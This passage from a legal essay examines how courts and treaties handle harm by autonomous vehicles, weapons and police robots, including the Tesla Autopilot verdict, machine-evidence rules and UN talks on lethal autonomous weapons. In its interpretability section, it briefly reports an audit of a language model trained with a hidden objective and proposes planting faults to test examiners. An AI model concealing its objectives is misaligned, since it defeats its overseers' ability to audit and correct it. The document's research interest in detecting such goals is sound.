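Some US courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. It would help her show that a defect is a likely cause, although under the directive the existence of a better product isn't enough to make this one defective. The boy's parents would find the reasoning harder to use. If the van's fleet injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, $R$ is below 1, and they would need figures for a narrower situation, such as children on wet streets.

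The presumption also affects whether a maker wants to investigate its robot's failures. If its engineers find out why the robot scalds people, it may have to disclose the finding. Without an investigation, it has nothing to disclose but also no evidence to rebut the presumption. A maker therefore has a reason to invest in explanations if it expects strong claims, but may prefer not to investigate if it expects weak ones.

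### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on an automated driving function concerns a crash in which a person was supposed to be driving. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

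Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee had to watch the road and be ready to take over. He was also pressing the accelerator. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with him separately, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla said the crash had nothing to do with its technology.

The two sides then fought over the car's data. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard* explains that Tesla cars normally upload a "snapshot" after a crash and then delete it from the Autopilot computer. In this case the upload took about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025), which read the trial transcripts and accuses Tesla of withholding the data. Tesla told the claimants it didn't have the data. The Spokesman-Review reports that a hacker working for the claimants recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers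 all along.

The hacker made an annotated video from the data. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that it showed the system plotting a path straight through the parked vehicle. He didn't testify, but the claimants' lawyers called an augmented video of the crash their most important evidence, according to a CBS News report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording*.

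On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla liable and, according to Claims Journal (2026), 33 percent responsible. Tesla was to pay $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Its share implies total compensatory damages of about $129 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on Tesla's side, lists the three features that the claimants said the car should have had:

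- a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one
- a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Florida courts ask either whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The Chamber argues that none of the three features was standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane can cause rear-end collisions. The claimants reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On November 9, 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal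 Crash Verdict*, 2026), and no ruling is known.

The claimants won without anyone explaining how Autopilot's networks worked. Anyone can establish that a car has no driver-facing camera or location block, and the video was powerful because it showed what the system planned. The case therefore supports the view that good records matter more in court than interpretability, but only partly, because the boy's lawyers couldn't blame the van for failing to monitor a driver. They would have to argue that the driving itself was defective, and would want to know why the van sped up.

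### Machine evidence in US courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party that calls an expert has to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, judges have also considered whether the method can be tested, has a known error rate, has been peer reviewed, has standards for its use, and is accepted in the field.

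Rule 702 clearly covers an engineer who testifies about replays of the accident. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the company shows the jury the van's own sentence, "Resume speed since the pedestrian has cleared our lane", without an expert. In May 2025, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a Rule 707 for such cases. Under the wording given in Bexis (2025), machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same evidence would have to meet them when it came from a witness.

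The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant, and that the committee decided to gather more input, including at a small conference planned for autumn 2026.

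For now, Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a debate about abolishing the rule because it mixes up whether the output is genuine with whether it is reliable. A complete log could prove that the van produced the sentence, but not that the sentence is true.

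### Does interpretability evidence meet the standard?

Buiten and colleagues say that courts mainly need explanations after the event, in terms that non-experts can follow. Courts may also ask what the company told users and certifiers beforehand, and how often and in what situations the whole fleet fails. The company can answer these questions with documents and statistics, even if its model is completely opaque.

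Evidence about the model itself has more trouble, especially with error rates.

| Evidence | What it could help prove | Can the other side test it? | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log entry, "pedestrian detected" | Defect and causation | Yes, against video | Yes, if the maker has measured its detector |
| A replay with one change | Causation | Yes, with the software and data | Only in part. Repeated runs don't measure how far the replay differs from the street |
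| The model's written reason | Causation, if the reason affected the path | Yes, by editing it and replaying | None for a claim about a single accident |
| A named internal feature | Causation, or what the maker knew | Yes, with access to the network | For the name, sometimes. For the claim that the feature caused this movement, no |
| A diagnosis from MIND, the robot monitor | Causation | Yes | Wrong in 33 of 48 OpenVLA failures |

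A replay must also be relevant to the legal question. It might show that the van would have stopped if the boy had worn a red coat instead of a blue one. Engineers can learn from that, but the coat's color isn't a defect in the van. The legal test is whether the accident would have happened without the defect, so it is more relevant for engineers to replay the scene with a corrected software release and check whether the van stops.

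Buiten and colleagues also warn that explanations based on changed inputs don't yet distinguish well between causation and correlation. Because the investigator changes the scene herself, a controlled replay avoids some of this problem, but not all of it. If she makes the boy taller, more of him also shows above the parked cars, and either change could be why the van stops.

Researchers could measure how often examiners name the wrong cause of a failure. They could train driving models with planted faults, such as braking only for adults, and give them to examiners who don't know which fault each model has. If the examiners named the right fault in 30 out of 30 models, the 3/n rule would put their error rate below about 10 percent. In 2025, Anthropic ran a small test of this kind on a language model with a hidden objective, and three of four teams found the objective. No comparable figure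 is known for driving models, so a judge would have good reason to exclude testimony from an expert who claims to have found the cause from a model's internal features alone. The expert could still testify about a replay prompted by those features.

### Criminal responsibility

*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes three ways scholars have tried to fit AI into criminal law. Under the first, a person who uses a machine to commit a crime is guilty as if the machine were a tool. Under the second, someone who builds or programs a machine may be guilty if the crime was a natural and probable consequence of doing so. The third, which is the most speculative, would hold a sufficiently autonomous machine itself criminally responsible.

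If somebody deliberately sends the van at the boy, a court can convict that person without understanding the network. The second model is more relevant to an accident, where the important evidence is what people at the company knew. An email in which an engineer warns that the van speeds up near children in the rain would prove more than any feature inside the network. Interpretability could matter indirectly, because a company that uses it to find such a fault and releases the van anyway does so knowingly. If the company never looked for faults, a prosecutor could argue that this was criminally negligent.

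So far, criminal cases after such accidents have mostly ended without anyone having to prove what went wrong with the machine. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor had earlier found no basis for charging Uber. Cruise's admission to federal prosecutors concerned a false report, not how its car drove.

### Paying without explaining

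The boy's leg costs the same to treat whatever made the van speed up. Under full strict liability, his parents would have to prove only that the van hit him and what the injury cost. They wouldn't need the network, a replay or an expert, and they might have the money within weeks. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still going on. A company couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody knows why its AI did something, and a plausible but false explanation couldn't mislead the court, because the reason would be irrelevant.

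Strict liability could also make machines safer. A company that must pay for every injury its machine causes saves money whenever it can prevent one for less than the injury would cost, and it knows the machine better than any judge does. It can look inside the network if that helps, or add a simple rule-based safety layer if that is cheaper, so courts and lawmakers wouldn't have to decide which kind of explanation is good enough.

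In several jurisdictions, a person who uses a motor vehicle can already be strictly liable for the harm it causes, Buiten and colleagues note. According to Singh and Singh, under a British act of 2018 the insurer compensates people injured by an automated vehicle that is driving itself, but can limit its liability if someone modified the software without permission or failed to update it. The EU directive doesn't go as far, because the claimant must still prove a defect or rely on a presumption of one.

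This is a convincing argument about compensation, because a state that wants injured people to get paid should not make them wait for interpretability research. But it leaves other tasks undone, most importantly prevention. If a fault injures five people a year at an average cost of €100,000 each, and finding it would cost €2 million, then compensating the injured costs no more than finding the fault for the first four years. If a van drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, its maker pays no damages. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that the Chamber calls liability an "innovation tax", while an association of claimants' lawyers says it gives companies an incentive to build safer products. Even with that incentive, a company has to find a fault before it can repair it.

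Companies also have to divide the damages among themselves. Under the EU directive, the boy can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can seek a contribution from the others. If one company supplied the camera, another the driving network and a third the van, they need to know whether the camera failed to capture the boy or the network failed to respond to him. They could avoid the question by agreeing on fixed shares in advance, but then a supplier that repairs its own component would keep only part of the resulting saving in damages.

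Nor does a payment to the boy settle whether anyone should go to prison for releasing the van.

His parents may also want to know what happened. The Molly survey suggests that many people expect the software to be able to recall it, though the survey didn't ask injured people what they wanted from a court. Lawsuits often don't provide an answer, since Tesla's crash cases are usually dismissed or settled, according to Fortune. Quick payment could make public trials even rarer. A state could have the insurer pay the parents at once and have an independent inspector, like those under Britain's 2024 act, investigate separately.

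## Machines that may use force

If the van injures someone, something has probably gone wrong, but a weapon's user may have intended the harm, so an injury alone doesn't show whether anyone broke the law. As with the van, someone has to decide before use whether to trust the weapon, and someone may have to establish after an attack what it did and why.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. One example would be a drone that circles over an area, looks for rocket launchers and dives into the ones it recognises. The definition would apparently exclude a drone sent against a particular formation that an officer has chosen, judging by the chair's explanation in a UN transcript from September 2026. According to The Express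 Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets themselves.

### What makes an attack lawful

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, has three main rules for attacks. Distinction lets attackers target fighters and military objects, but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

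Tests can measure much of what distinction requires, but machines with the same score can make different proportions of mistaken attacks in different places. Suppose a group of drones checks every vehicle in an area, recognises 99 percent of launchers, and mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks for launchers. About 1 percent of its attacks would hit a truck in a desert with 2 launchers and 20 trucks, compared with about half on a supply road with 2 launchers and 2,000 trucks.

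Proportionality is harder to test. Suppose a launcher stands next to a house.

| | 9:00 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The launcher is about to fire at a bridge that 300 soldiers are crossing | The soldiers have crossed, and the launcher has no rockets left |
| Drone's confidence that it is a launcher | 98% | 98% |
| Civilians the attack would probably kill | 2 | 2 |
| Military advantage | Large | Small |
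| Proportionate? | Quite possibly | Probably not |

The drone's camera could record the same image both times. Test scores cannot show how many civilian deaths would be excessive, because the law sets no fixed ratio of deaths to military advantage, and the advantage depends on the battle. An engineer who programmed a ratio would be making the legal judgement, and someone would still have to reassess the advantage at 11:00.

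A commander can make the judgement in advance by allowing the drone to attack only in a small area until 9:30, but must be able to predict what it will do there. Utrecht University made this argument to the UN group, according to a UN transcript. In the law of armed conflict, precautions and proportionality both depend on people being able to foresee an attack's effects, though predictability isn't a separate rule.

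### Which words should the rules contain?

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In a position paper that year, it described these as weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest.

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Developers have to test weapons in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. For weapons that use AI, the directive also applies the department's AI principles. One of these, traceability, requires that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology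 and that its methods, data sources and documentation be transparent and auditable. A developer could meet many of these requirements without knowing what any signal inside a weapon's neural network represents.

In the UN talks, countries argued over the same words until the last day.

| Date | Wording |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The draft bans using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but doesn't use the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable" |
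| September 1, 2026 | A newer draft includes provisions for all four |
| September 3 | "Explainable" is gone. The United States asks to delete the paragraph with the other three, and Israel agrees |
| September 4–5 | The group adopts a report without any of the four |

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants had already objected in January that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The September 1 wording comes from a statement in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The organisation's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final deletions and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but doesn't link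 each deletion to a country.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic, unofficial transcript, records why some states resisted the words. Israel complained that it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to the law of armed conflict. The United States wanted a clearer link to that law, but was willing to work on the terms if they stayed. Turkey objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise". Pakistan agreed, but argued that a weapon must be predictable enough for people to anticipate its effects, and that accountability requires traceability.

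The complaint about unclear terms is partly justified. Nottingham University proposed defining explainability as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. Engineers could probably demonstrate that understanding with tests alone. Britain treated traceability as closely related to explainability and said traceability included reconstructing the "decision logic" behind an AI system's outputs. For a neural network, that could require the interpretability methods described earlier. Countries that regretted losing the word "explainable" may therefore have wanted quite different duties.

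Some of the substance seems to have survived in the adopted report. The group's chair, presenting the report in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, said its safety measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

The review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the report. Countries agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument, but not on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia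 and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them.

### Can lawyers review a weapon that nobody can explain?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires member states to review new weapons and determine whether using them would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Turkey haven't joined, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Ukraine told the UN group that some countries outside the treaty have effective review procedures, while some members have none.

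A lawyer can lawfully review a weapon that nobody can explain, because Article 36 is about the weapon's use and doesn't require reviewers to understand its mechanism. To review an artillery shell, for example, a lawyer needs to know how widely the shells scatter, but not how the explosive works. A lawyer could probably also approve an opaque network that defends a ship by firing only at fast incoming missiles over open sea, because tests can cover most of the situations it will face.

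The launcher-hunting drone is a more difficult case. Its network might respond to any truck carrying long tubes, including one that delivers water pipes. If the test range had no pipe trucks, the tests would not reveal this. The lawyer could then approve the drone only for places that closely resemble the range, or refuse to approve it. A careful reviewer can still review an opaque system, but opacity can reduce the uses they can approve, sometimes leaving none that are useful. If engineers found an internal feature for "long tubes", they would know to test the drone on pipe trucks.

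Software updates complicate reviews further. The December draft recommended a new review after changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. In September the United States said it couldn't accept the equivalent paragraph, and Russia appears to have wanted to delete it as redundant. Repeated reviews would burden a drone maker that retrains its network every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage, but the retraining could also cause the network to start misidentifying civilian trucks.

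### Soldiers are opaque too

People who favor relying on tests can point to soldiers, as they do to licensed drivers. Armies train soldiers, watch how they behave and punish them when they break the law, all without examining their brains. A soldier can explain a decision afterwards, but the explanation may be wrong. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but gave reasons such as better quality.

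This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation from a machine, but it doesn't show that a test score is enough. A soldier who hears that the troops have crossed the bridge can work out that destroying the launcher is now less important, even if no one trained him for that exact situation. He can also ask his commander. If he misjudges a truck, other soldiers won't necessarily make the same mistake, whereas a thousand drones running the same network might.

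According to the December draft, the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. A court can try a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian, but if the drone hits the house at 11:00, the court has to look at the people who built, approved and launched the drone. The commander may have been careless to launch a weapon whose behaviour he couldn't predict, but a war-crimes conviction generally requires intent and knowledge. The state remains responsible, although that might mean compensation rather than a criminal trial.

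Tested reliability can be enough for a weapon that defends a ship in open water, where there is little context to judge. It can be enough for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians only if a person has judged proportionality for that place and time and the weapon stays within those limits.

### What is harder than on the road

An enemy has every reason to trick a weapon into hitting the wrong thing, while other road users don't normally try to trick the van. The enemy might mount wooden tubes on an old truck as a decoy, or hide a launcher under a civilian tarpaulin. A failure rate from 3,000 trials is informative only if the next attack resembles those trials, and the enemy will try to make it different. Testers can play the enemy, as the US directive requires, but they can't anticipate every trick.

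Explanations can also be useful to the enemy. If an army disclosed that its drone relies on long tubes, the enemy would know what to build and what to hide. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the weapon. Turkey put on record that nothing in the September report should require countries to share source code or training data. Inspectors with security clearance could still examine a weapon without publishing what they find.

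A one-way drone destroys itself and its memory when it hits the target, so there may be no recording to examine after an attack, and any wreckage may be in enemy hands. The drone could transmit its last images and its reason for attacking, but the enemy may be jamming the radio link. Jamming is one reason armies want drones that can act alone. Utrecht University suggested that states keep operational logs good enough to review how a weapon functioned, but a one-way drone would have to send out its log before impact.

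When a recording does survive, readable software can help as much as it did after the Tempe crash. It helped after a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Iraq and Kuwait in March 2003, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. Britain's defence ministry found that the programmed criteria for such missiles were very broad, which engineers could fix.

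Weapons also have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage record. Attacks are far rarer than car journeys and vary much more, and often nobody reliably counts the civilians hurt. An army that claims its drone makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would have to find comparable attacks by soldiers, with equally good information about who died.

### Police robots

There are no known well-documented cases of a police robot deciding by itself to use force, though some police forces may have robots that can. In Dallas in 2016, police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot, but officers made the decision and controlled the robot remotely. In 2022, San Francisco's city legislators voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, with senior officers making the decision, but reversed the vote a week later after protests.

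Outside armed conflict, police can't weigh a bystander's life against a military advantage. Under international standards, they may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and may intentionally kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. An officer can often justify a shot by saying he feared for his own life. A robot has no life to protect, so if a man with a knife threatens only the robot, it should normally back away or let him damage it.

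Suppose a patrol robot fires a stun device at a man who was holding a phone. Under the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*, US courts ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene, whatever the officer's motive. A court might apply this test to the robot using its sensor records, without a full account of its network. The court would still need to know whether the robot had detected a weapon, whether it had warned the man, and whether it could have waited.

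Under European human-rights law, officers who make a mistake can rely on an honest belief that they held for good reasons, but a robot has no such belief. The European Court of Human Rights also examines how the authorities planned and controlled an operation, so the police would have to defend the decision to send out the robot. Showing that they had tested it with phones, knives and toy guns might justify trusting the robot in general, but the man is entitled to ask why force was necessary against him. The police couldn't answer him with a log entry such as "person raised weapon" unless they could show that the robot had detected a weapon-like object and that this detection caused it to fire.
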